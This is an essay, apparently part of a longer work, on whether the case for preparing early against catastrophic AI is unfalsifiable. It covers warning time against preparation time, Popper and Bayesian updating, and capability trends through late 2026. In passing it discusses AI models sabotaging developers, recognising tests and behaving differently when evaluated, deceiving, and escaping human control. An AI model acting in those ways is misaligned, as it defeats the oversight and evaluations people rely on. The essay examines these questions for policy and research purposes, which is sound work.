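# Is the case for preparing early for dangerous AI unfalsifiable?

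## The case for preparing early and the charge against it

People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, often argue that society has to build safeguards before anyone can prove they are needed, because clear evidence that AI is catastrophically dangerous would arrive too late to act on. This is the early-preparation argument. The worst outcome its advocates have in mind is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Critics reply that if advocates can explain away the lack of evidence, no observation could count against their argument, and the same reasoning could justify anything. This is the unfalsifiability charge. It takes its name from the idea that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

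In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the position of those who fear that AI will kill humanity "non-scientific" and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He said the main answer he heard was "You can't prove it won't happen!"

A year later two other sceptics, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, granted the advocates' central point. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay mostly about numerical forecasts of doom, they wrote that "by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late". They added in the next sentence that governments must still set priorities and do not worry much about alien invasion. Whether policy can follow both sentences depends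 on exactly what the early-preparation argument claims.

### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. Arrival: AI systems with dangerous capabilities may appear within the period for which governments and companies now plan.
2. Control: people may find it hard to keep such systems aligned, meaning in pursuit of the aims their developers and users intend, or to contain them if they are misaligned.
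3. Late evidence: clear evidence of the danger would come only shortly before the harm became irreversible.
4. Slow safeguards: the safeguards that would prevent the harm take longer to build than that interval.
5. Worthwhile cost: safeguards begun early would work, and would cost less than the harm they can be expected to prevent.

Support for these premises varies a good deal. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that they were highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive, but found it plausible that developers will build it by 2030. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider range, in which progress by 2030 could plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A few specific capabilities would be enough for a catastrophe, as Dan Hendrycks and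 colleagues pointed out in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), so the premise does not require AI that can do everything a person can.

The control premise rests largely on the difficulty of supervising highly capable AI. Shah and colleagues expect that people will struggle to oversee future systems more capable than themselves, especially as the gap grows. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

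Advocates give several reasons for expecting late evidence, and refuting one would not refute the others. Capabilities might jump suddenly. AI systems might take over AI research and speed it up so much that, in the DeepMind group's account, people would have very little calendar time to notice a problem and react. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous capability. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) adds that most ways of gathering empirical evidence about the risk involve building powerful AI, which raises the risk if there is one. Critics have more reason to attack the premise that evidence will come late than the other four premises, because it explains why the evidence is missing.

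Security is the best example of a slow safeguard. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), protecting AI developers' software from the most capable cyberattackers would take years of concerted effort and require going far beyond what leading laboratories do now. Legislation is also slow. But many safeguards are quick, and a developer can sometimes just add a filter or withdraw a feature, so the premise is true of only some safeguards.

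The cost premise is easiest to defend when the safeguard is cheap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises governments to plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be far worse than building evaluation infrastructure too soon. A ban on AI development would cost much more than that infrastructure, so its advocates would have to redo the comparison and also show that the ban would work.

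### Warning time and preparation time

The late-evidence and slow-safeguards premises together make a claim about two lengths of time. Let warning time, *W*, be the time between the first clear evidence of a danger and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. Let preparation time, *L*, be the time people need to build the safeguards that would prevent it. Anyone who waits for clear evidence before starting will finish in time only if *L* is no longer than *W*. Early preparation is necessary when

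*W* < *L*.

Suppose, for illustration, that clear evidence would appear two years before the harm became unpreventable, and that the safeguard takes five years to build. A government that starts work when the evidence appears would finish three years late, so to finish on time it has to start at least three years (*L* − *W*) before the evidence appears. If the warning time were six years, the government could wait for the evidence and still finish a year early.

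Advocates do not always spell out two limits on what the inequality shows. It does not by itself mean that work must begin today. If the clear evidence is twenty years away, the figures above put the latest safe start seventeen years from now. The argument therefore also needs the arrival premise, and evidence about the pace of AI progress bears on it. The inequality also has to be applied to each safeguard separately, because *L* differs between them. If a misuse filter takes six months to build and a secure data centre takes five years, a warning time of two years gives a reason to start early on the data centre but not on the filter.

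*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) states a related condition. It compares τ_AI, the typical interval between consequential capability changes reaching deployment, with τ_response, the time people need to assess those changes and respond adequately. When τ_AI < τ_response, change outpaces response. The paper warns that this does not show existing safeguards to be inadequate, since restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and developers may hold back deployment until more controls are ready. It also does not show that the gap between capability and control is widening, which would require capability to grow faster than control (dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt). Similarly, *W* < *L* implies that waiting would fail if harm is coming, but not that harm is coming.

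Some popular analogies for the argument miss this structure. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, borrowed one from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it at once. Hendrycks and colleagues compared AI to Covid-19, where it would have been a mistake to wait for full understanding before acting. Both examples are good answers to someone who thinks a distant or half-understood danger can wait. But in both, people can already see signs of the danger, because astronomers have spotted the ship and the first patients are ill. The early-preparation argument has to justify work before such signs appear, which is harder.

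In his essay, Yudkowsky more usefully demands that anyone who proposes doing nothing yet about the aliens be able to produce a schedule of what to do and how long before the landing to do it. If they can't, others could infer that they are merely procrastinating. The demand applies equally to advocates of early preparation, who should give their critics an estimate of *L* for each safeguard they want and explain why they expect *W* to be shorter.

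In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, recorded shortly after his essay came out, Andreessen said that engineers build a technology, test it, find the risks and then work out how to contain them, and that this process has served people well for thousands of years. This amounts to an empirical claim that warning time has been long enough in the past and will be long enough for AI. Advocates of early preparation deny that claim. Shah and colleagues say that developers cannot wait to see the most severe harms happen before deciding how to mitigate them.

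The interviewer then put Andreessen's own question to him, asking what finding would change his view. Andreessen pointed to existing systems and asked, "Are they seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth?" He was partly joking, but as a test this would come out positive only when control was already slipping away and *W* was close to zero. A critic who will accept no earlier sign has a falsifiable view, but it is of no use for deciding when to prepare.

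### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Governments commissioned the report after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and it makes no policy recommendations.

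The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities leapt suddenly. The 2026 summary speaks more mildly of leaving society "vulnerable". Only the 2025 wording amounts to the claim that warning time can run out, and a reader can accept that a dilemma exists without accepting that claim.

Acting too early has concrete disadvantages. Some current rules use the amount of computing power that went into training a model to decide which risk-management duties apply to it. Developers have since found ways to improve a model's abilities by using more computing power when it answers, after training, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may undermine such thresholds. A legislature that set its threshold early based it on a method of progress that then changed. Bengio and colleagues also observe that the best systems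 improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years. Advocates can use this as a reason to begin drafting now, but it is an equally good reason to expect that a law drafted now will fit badly when it comes into force.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They argue that the state owes a fuller explanation when a policy imposes heavy burdens and spreads them unevenly. Their example is restricting the open release of AI models, which would require the people and companies who benefit from open models to give them up because of a speculative future risk. The objection applies even if the risk is real, because it concerns what a government may impose before it can justify the policy to its citizens.

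Many people who ask for more evidence don't claim that the case for preparing early is unfalsifiable. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence can block action. It describes the camp it opposes as diverse and generally reluctant to adopt "highly committal policy absent compelling evidence". Someone in that camp can believe that compelling evidence is possible but has not yet arrived. They would then disagree with advocates of early preparation about *W* and *L*, and about which policies count as highly committal.

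### Three complaints in one charge

The charge proper bundles together three complaints, and an answer to one leaves the others standing.

One charge, aimed at the late-evidence premise, is that nothing could disconfirm the case for preparing early. Advocates expect quiet years before the danger appears and take alarming years as confirmation that it is near, so they seem to be right whatever happens. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks the arguments of prominent figures into numbered premises, sets out Andreessen's version. He argues that claims without testable hypotheses or predictive models are speculation, that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, and that arguments for existential AI risk fail on both counts. (He also sees a contradiction in an AI clever enough to destroy the world yet derailed by a bug, but that is a separate objection, which readers can assess without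 any observation.) The paper lists as implicit the premise that these arguments are unfalsifiable. This premise is the weakest part of the reasoning, because Andreessen observed that his questions "go mainly unanswered", and unanswered questions may still have answers.

Another complaint is that the argument justifies any restriction. Andreessen listed proposals ranging from a ban on AI development to airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war, and said that their proponents reason from the fact that nobody can rule out a catastrophe. The fault he describes lies in the cost premise. If an advocate treats the possible harm as unlimited, every restriction does less damage than that harm and passes the test. This fault has little to do with falsifiability, since a testable prediction that an asteroid will strike in ten years could justify drastic measures, while a vague, untestable worry may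 justify only a modest research grant.

The last complaint is that the argument would justify any transfer of power to the companies already in the lead. In Andreessen's version, AI executives stand to profit from rules that shut out start-ups and open-source rivals, even if the people campaigning for those rules are sincere. He said this can happen even when the campaigners are right about the danger, so no amount of evidence for the danger would answer this complaint.

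The complaints also fit some advocates better than others. Shah and colleagues defend early preparation in a form that evidence could count against at several points. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large discontinuous jumps while the inputs to them grow gradually. They say that a single step from today's chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete would very likely bring some major problem they had failed to foresee. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to later work. For misuse, they plan to test whether a model has a dangerous capability and to introduce the mitigations only if it does, so the test results affect what they do.

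Other advocates think doom is nearly certain. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) directs the charge of unfalsifiability at that book by name. These advocates replace "may" with "will" in the arrival and control premises, so they carry a heavier burden of proof. "You can't prove it won't happen" is a fair reply to someone who says that catastrophe is impossible, and combined with a short warning time it can support cheap preparation, but it does not support near certainty or a restriction that only near certainty would justify.

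## What it means for a warning to be unfalsifiable

When Andreessen asked what would falsify the hypothesis, he was using a test the philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s to tell science from non-science. Popper noticed that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, while a single black one refutes it, and concluded that a theory is scientific only if it rules something out. One of his examples was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which predicted how far the sun's gravity would bend starlight. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, and a different result would have counted heavily against the theory. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler. Adler could say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it acts from feelings of inferiority, and so does a man who dies trying to save the child. Because Adler could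 explain both men's behavior, neither case could show that he was wrong.

Popper accepted that an unfalsifiable claim could be true. Atomism began as untestable speculation in ancient Greece and became physics some two thousand years later. The Transmitter's *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?* suggests that untestable theories may still be useful in a field as young as neuroscience. An unfalsifiable warning may therefore be true, but observation cannot support it, because a result that would be the same whether or not the warning were true is not evidence for it. Anyone who wants a government to act on such a warning has to find other support for it.

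### Claims with and without a deadline

Whether someone can refute a claim often depends on whether it has a date. The blog post *Falsificationism is false* gives the example of the claim that life exists somewhere beyond Earth. Finding life on one planet would prove it, but if there are infinitely many planets, no finite number of barren ones could refute it, because the next one might have life. The claim that "AI will one day cause a catastrophe" has the same form, because however many years pass without a catastrophe, one could still happen later.

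The claim "AI will cause a catastrophe by the end of 2035" can be falsified, because it is false if 1 January 2036 arrives without one. The person who made it can set a new date, but listeners can count how often they have done so. The arrival premise of the early-preparation argument refers to the period for which governments and companies now plan, so it becomes refutable once an advocate says how long that period is.

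Being falsifiable doesn't make a claim more credible. "AI will never cause a catastrophe" is falsifiable because one catastrophe would refute it. Its denial, "AI will someday cause a catastrophe", is not, because a catastrophe could always come later. If falsifiability were a sign of truth, we would have to favor the first claim merely because it says "never".

### Hard to check in time

Some claims are untestable in principle. Bertrand Russell's example was the hypothesis that the world sprang into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. Nothing anyone could ever observe would count against it. Other claims are untestable only in practice, because the observation that would settle them is too expensive or comes too late to be useful.

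The early-preparation argument has the practical problem, because nobody can safely let the worst outcome happen to see whether the prediction of it was right. But its late-evidence and slow-safeguards premises are about warning time (*W*) and preparation time (*L*), either of which might turn out long or short. If clear evidence of a danger appeared and people then built the safeguard with a year to spare, *W* would have been longer than *L* and the argument would have been wrong about that danger. People can measure *L* for many safeguards now.

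The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, states the problem in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) when explaining why it does not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. It says that the abilities that concern it most cannot be shown yet, and that "by the time they can" be, "it will be too late". But it also supports other people's efforts to demonstrate precursor abilities. If precursors exist, people can look for them, and failing to find them ought to be some evidence against the warning.

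One commenter under MIRI's post argued that even this may not help much. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines optimise for it. The commenter considered an extreme version, in which almost any goal people could write down would lead to human extinction if a powerful enough AI pursued it to the limit. Even if that were true of the real world, it would be false of any environment simple enough for researchers to analyse fully or to run such an AI in, because simple environments allow safe goals that the real world does not. The experiments would therefore look reassuring whether or not the extreme version was true of the real world. That is a good reason to discount reassuring results from toy environments, but not a reason to believe the extreme version.

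### What survival shows

If a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so anyone who checks will find that humanity has survived so far. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against quoting probabilities of AI doom, asks what outcome would show that an estimate of 30 per cent was wrong. If AI goes well, the forecaster can point to the other 70 per cent, and if it goes badly, there may be no one left to correct.

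How strongly survival counts as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 1 means the observation favours neither. Suppose one person thinks AI has carried a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in each of the past ten years, and another thinks the chance was zero. The probability of surviving all ten years was about 90 per cent on the first view (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90) and 100 per cent on the second. The ratio is 0.9, so survival is only weak evidence against the first view. If the first person had instead put the chance at 50 per cent a year, survival would be very strong evidence against that view, because its probability would have been less than one in a thousand.

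Most advocates of early preparation make neither claim. They expect the danger to come from systems more capable than any that exist, so they and their critics both expected everyone to be alive today, and the ratio is very close to 1. In a parable in Yudkowsky's *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, the spokesman for a Ponzi scheme tells sceptics to ignore theory and look at the record, since everyone who invested got back 144 per cent of their money two years later. But a Ponzi scheme pays out until it collapses, so the payments don't distinguish it from an honest fund. The parable is a good answer to someone who treats survival as proof of safety. It doesn't show that AI resembles a Ponzi scheme, which would take other evidence, just as an investor would want to see a fund's accounts to tell whether it was a fraud.

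### The dispute under MIRI's post

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* the next year, replied to MIRI's post with one of the more careful versions of the unfalsifiability charge. He understood several people at MIRI to put the chance of doom this century above 80 per cent unless the world pauses AI development, and he put it below 20 per cent himself. MIRI's researchers, he wrote, rarely make novel predictions about what will happen before doom, "making their theories of doom appear unfalsifiable". He objected to their confidence because a model good enough to justify near certainty about doom should also yield some predictions about the years before it that other people can check.

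Yudkowsky's answer is that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps leading to them. Barnett knew this answer and called it a cop-out. Other commenters defended it by pointing out that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now, and that anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat them without predicting its moves. One reply was that climate forecasts for 2100 nearly always come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can likewise say where it should appear in the sky before it hits.

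Barnett granted that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict than the steps leading to them, as when a chemical reaction settles into a known equilibrium. But chemists have strong evidence that it will settle there. In the chess example, too, people have watched the program win thousands of games, and both sides know the rules and who is playing whom. It is far from clear that humanity and AI will face each other as two opponents in a single game. In both examples people can predict the end without knowing the middle, but they rely on evidence from earlier cases, which the prediction of AI doom lacks.

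Daniel Kokotajlo, who publishes detailed forecasts of AI progress, asked Barnett whether the same complaints applied to him. Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's opinions "unfalsifiable", because Kokotajlo had often said in detail what he expected in the next several years. Kokotajlo answered that his views were similar to MIRI's but less extreme. If both were right, much of Barnett's complaint was about how MIRI presents its theory, since someone with a similar theory had made predictions from it.

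In a later, fuller reply, Kokotajlo wrote that falsifiability is "a symmetric two-place relation", meaning that it holds between two theories and holds equally in both directions. If a pessimist and an optimist predict the same events up to some time *T*, nothing that happens before *T* can favour either theory. Someone who says "doom is unfalsifiable, therefore no doom" is making a mistake and should instead say that they found doom unlikely to begin with and do not expect to see anything that would change their mind.

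Martin Randall objected that falsifiability is not symmetric. He gave the example of the claim that Jesus will come again. If Jesus returns tomorrow, the opposite claim is refuted, but if he does not, neither claim is. Over any finite period, then, only the claim that Jesus will not return is falsifiable. Randall also imagined a theory that the sky could be green or not green. No colour of sky could contradict it, whereas a blue sky would contradict a theory that the sky is green. He would call theories that merely make the same predictions "indistinguishable" and keep "unfalsifiable" for a theory that no test could contradict.

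Kokotajlo replied that a believer in the Second Coming thinks there is at least a small chance it will happen tomorrow, so each day without it is slight evidence against the belief, and enough such days would nearly refute it. He said that by Randall's strict standard, the mainstream theories of cosmology would also be unfalsifiable, because they assign tiny probabilities to almost any observation. Randall answered that those theories come with background assumptions that rule out such improbable observations.

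Randall and Barnett both used "unfalsifiable" in its usual sense. Kokotajlo was right that a lack of testable differences between pessimists and optimists gives nobody a reason to side with the optimists, and this is the inference that matters for policy. But the symmetry he describes holds only while the two theories give every observation the same probability. A theory that allows for every outcome has to spread its probability across all of them, so it loses ground to a rival that made a more specific prediction and was right. If one forecaster gave a 90 per cent chance to what then happened and another gave it 50 per cent, the event favours the first over the second by a ratio of 1.8, although it refutes neither.

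Kokotajlo also pointed out that the pessimists' opponents had changed over time. Earlier critics said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, was not coming. Later ones accepted that it was coming but denied that it would kill everyone. The pessimists' predictions differed from those of the earlier critics, and Kokotajlo thought the evidence had favoured the pessimists. They can't claim the same credit against Barnett, who also expects powerful AI. Kokotajlo rated MIRI below some other groups because it made too few novel predictions, though he thought it did better than most prominent commentators on AGI. So Barnett's complaint is a fair reason not to accept a figure above 80 per cent on MIRI's authority. It doesn't support his own figure of below 20 per cent, which depends on his separate argument that technology has a good record.

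### Excuses that can be tested

Falsification is also less clear-cut than the swan example suggests. The physicist Pierre Duhem observed in 1906 that nobody tests a theory in isolation. To get a prediction out of theory *H*, a scientist has to add auxiliary assumptions *A*, such as that the telescope works. If *H* and *A* together imply an observation *E*, and *E* does not occur, then *H* or *A* is false, but logic alone is not enough to tell which. W.V.O. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). In *Last post on Popper (I hope)?* (2005), the statistician Andrew Gelman printed a letter from a correspondent very sympathetic to Popper, who called the view of falsification on Gelman's blog a little too simple and suggested that he read Quine's paper.

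Anyone can protect a theory from a failed prediction by blaming an auxiliary assumption, and sometimes they are right to. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune close to the predicted position. When Mercury strayed too, they supposed another planet and named it Vulcan, but nobody found it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory of gravity. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its repairs predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if its repairs only explain each failure after it has happened.

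Suppose an advocate expects AI models to sabotage their developers' work, and tests find no sabotage. The advocate may answer that the models knew they were being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. On its own, this answer could explain away any test that finds no sabotage. But it also implies that models should behave worse when the test looks more like real use, and researchers can check that. If the behaviour does not get worse and the advocate then offers a new explanation that makes no testable prediction, Lakatos would call the programme degenerating. Critics of the early-preparation argument should also make testable predictions. When a model misbehaves in a test, they often say that the scenario was contrived, and they should then be willing to predict that ordinary use will not produce the same behaviour.

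### Belief that moves in both directions

Bayesian reasoning replaces the question of whether an observation refutes a claim with the question of how far it should shift belief. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A second rule follows from the laws of probability. A person's present belief in a hypothesis *H* has to equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after seeing *E* and after not seeing it, weighted by how likely each is:

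P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*).

If seeing *E* would raise someone's belief in a claim, then not seeing *E* must lower it. Their current belief is an average of the two beliefs they could end up with, weighted by how likely each outcome is, and an average can't be lower than both. People call this conservation of expected evidence.

Suppose an advocate of early preparation thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the next generation of AI models will be dangerously misaligned. Developers are about to test the models for sabotage. The advocate thinks the test has a 60 per cent chance of finding sabotage if the models are dangerously misaligned and a 20 per cent chance if they are not, because harmless models sometimes misbehave in tests too. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3, so it would move the odds from 1:4 to 3:4 and raise the advocate's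 estimate to 43 per cent. A clean result has a ratio of 40/80, or 0.5, so it would move the odds from 1:4 to 1:8 and lower the estimate to 11 per cent.

Now suppose the advocate thinks misaligned models would often recognise the test and behave well, so the test would catch them only 30 per cent of the time.

| | Chance of finding sabotage if misaligned | Chance if not misaligned | Belief after sabotage | Belief after a clean result |
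|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models rarely recognise the test | 60% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Models often recognise the test | 30% | 20% | 27% | 18% |

A clean result now lowers belief only from 20 to 18 per cent, as the advocate would say it should, but a result showing sabotage raises it only to 27 per cent. An advocate who cites evaluation awareness to discount clean results must also discount alarming results from the same test. If the test distinguished the two kinds of model no better than chance, neither result should change anyone's belief.

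Some advocates may take both quiet and alarming years as signs that they are right, as critics complain, but no consistent set of probabilities allows this. The more strongly someone expects confirming evidence, the more its absence must lower their estimate. Suppose they put the probability of danger at 20 per cent, are 95 per cent sure of seeing an alarming incident this year, and plan to move up to only 21 per cent when it comes. To be consistent, they must drop to 1 per cent if no such incident occurs.

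In the same thread, a commenter posting as TurnTrout applied the rule to MIRI, whose researchers seemed to have grown more confident of doom over the years. If observations had made them more confident, he argued, other observations would have made them less confident, so their view had been falsifiable all along. He found that people sympathetic to MIRI tended to deny this. Another commenter replied that a mathematician can learn something overnight without observing anything. That is true, but a person whose confidence grew through reasoning can set out that reasoning for others to check.

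Duncan Sabien, who is close to MIRI, wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that its core predictions about how models would be misaligned at current levels of sophistication "are being borne out", and he mentioned deception and hacking. If deception in today's models supports MIRI's views, its absence would have been evidence against them. The deception supports MIRI's views over Barnett's only if it was less likely on Barnett's view than on MIRI's.

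Cosmos Institute objects that numbers like these only describe the speaker's state of mind, because there is no set of past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate, and two people who give 50 and 95 per cent can both be consistent. The objection also applies to the 60 and the 20 above, which are judgements. They are useful only if the advocate writes them down before seeing the result, since an advocate who chose them afterwards could make it support any conclusion. The institute's essay goes too far, though, when it says that no observation could settle such a disagreement. If the two people agree on what a test result would mean, a clean result lowers both estimates, and enough such results will bring both close to zero. The essay itself recommends testable conjectures about, for example, which training methods produce deceptive behaviour, and the likelihood ratios have to come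 from tests of those conjectures.

### What would make the speaker less worried?

Advocates who accept the rule on expected evidence can say what they would have to observe to become less worried. The observation should be possible before the harm occurs, and they should think it has a real chance of happening. "I will relax once superintelligence has been running safely for ten years" fails the first condition. Anyone who asks them should also find out how much less worried they would be, since a drop in their estimate of the risk from 90 to 89 per cent would not change any policy.

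Even people with extreme views can give good answers about what would change their minds. One commenter under MIRI's post said he had grown more worried partly because other people's reasons for optimism kept turning out to have visible flaws. He therefore predicted that "we will continue to not have a clear theory of alignment". He would be wrong if researchers produced such a theory and it survived scrutiny. The answer can be even simpler for the premise that safeguards are slow to build. An advocate who says that a secure data centre takes five years to build should worry less if a company builds one in eighteen months.

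Listeners can also use the question to judge the speaker. Kokotajlo counted this among the uses of talk about falsifiability, since fortune-tellers and pundits often avoid predictions that differ from what their listeners already expect. *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023), an economics paper, models a tester who hires a self-described expert to produce a theory and pays according to how well it performs. It argues that demanding a falsifiable theory can expose worthless ones, provided that a real expert can gather more information. By that reasoning, the question is fairest to people who could investigate further, such as researchers with access to AI models, and a vague answer should count more heavily against them than against a worried member of the public.

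Critics should have to say what would make them more worried. Andreessen's answer, computers declaring themselves emperor of earth, would come too late to inform a decision about preparing early, as would the ten years of safe superintelligence. A speaker on either side who has no answer may still be right, but cannot cite events as evidence for their view.

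## A slowdown in AI capabilities as counter-evidence

The arrival premise, that dangerous AI may appear within current planning periods, is the easiest of the five to check against data, because many people measure how quickly AI improves. If improvement stopped, dangerous AI would probably arrive later, if at all. Society would then have longer to prepare, which would weaken the case for starting now.

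A plateau could appear in benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, if new models scored no better than old ones. Scores also stop rising when models approach the top of the scale, so a line that goes flat at 98 per cent is weaker evidence of a plateau than one that goes flat at 40. A plateau could also appear in the length of task that AI can finish. The nonprofit METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tests AI agents on over a hundred software tasks and estimates each agent's time horizon. A 50 per cent horizon of two hours means that METR expects the agent to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The returns to computing power could also fall. Developers improve their models partly by multiplying the computing power they use, and if each multiplication improved the models less than the one before, progress could slow even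 while spending rose.

### Five quiet years

The effect of a delay on the argument is easiest to see with numbers, which here are only illustrative. Let dangerous AI have a constant yearly rate of arrival *λ*, spread evenly through the year. Then

chance of no arrival in *t* years = e^(−*λt*).

Someone might think that the arrival rate of dangerous AI is equally likely to be 30 per cent a year or 3 per cent a year. If five years then pass without an arrival, the probability of that was about 22 per cent on the fast hypothesis (e^(−1.5)) and 86 per cent on the slow one (e^(−0.15)), a likelihood ratio of about 0.26. Their belief in the fast hypothesis should fall from 50 per cent to about 21 per cent.

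The same formula gives the chance that dangerous AI arrives before people finish a safeguard that takes five years to build.

| Yearly rate of arrival | Chance of five years without arrival | Chance of arrival before the safeguard is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 78% |
| 10% | 61% | 39% |
| 3% | 86% | 14% |
| 1% | 95% | 5% |

If a plateau led a government to lower its estimate of the rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of being caught without the safeguard would drop from about 39 per cent to about 5 per cent. Assuming the harm would be equally bad in both cases, the government should be willing to spend roughly an eighth as much on having the safeguard ready in time. A cheap safeguard would still be worth starting, though an expensive one might not be. A plateau therefore weakens the case for early preparation in proportion to the fall in risk, without eliminating it.

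The constant rate is a simplification. Someone who never expected dangerous AI before the late 2030s learns almost nothing from five years without it. And if AI improved steeply during those five years, dangerous AI could be more likely to arrive in the sixth year than it was in the first. Evidence that capabilities have stopped improving would be a much better guide to the future than the absence of disaster so far, and people have claimed several times to see such evidence.

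### Late 2024 and GPT-5

In late 2024 many commentators concluded that training ever larger models had stopped yielding worthwhile gains. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are skeptical of predictions of superintelligence, later described this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) as a big shift in the story people told, based on "almost no new information". Developers found other ways to make progress. They gave models more computing power to use when answering, and they relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. This method works best in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer.

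The next apparent sign of a slowdown came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many people found it a disappointing advance after the hype. Narayanan and Kapoor thought these critics had misread the release. OpenAI had concentrated on usability, and the main change for everyday users was a switch that automatically chose which model should answer. Before GPT-5, fewer than 1 per cent of users used "thinking" models on any given day, even though the models had been in ChatGPT for nearly a year. GPT-5 raised that figure dramatically. The release was therefore a poor measure of how far the technology could go.

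METR's time horizons kept lengthening through both episodes. From 2019 to 2025 they doubled about every seven months. By October 2026, METR's fit to data since 2023 gave a doubling time of about 129 days (95 per cent confidence interval 104 to 158 days), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, had a 50 per cent time horizon of about 12 hours. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure after correcting a statistical mistake.

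Several newer models had no published time horizon, because METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models. Anyone who looked at the chart that summer could have mistaken the end of the line for a plateau. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

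The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index, and estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the end of 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, when GPT-5 was released, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Neither figure shows a slowdown, but the difference between them is not good evidence of acceleration, because they come from different versions of the index.

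Scores on two tests meant to be hard for AI also rose steeply. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve. According to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent at its release in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September under the foundation's standard conditions. On the hardest tier of Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, though Epoch corrected the problem set in between. Scores on that tier now have almost no room to rise, so a flat score in 2027 would not be evidence of a slowdown.

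### Faster at Anthropic, slower on real work

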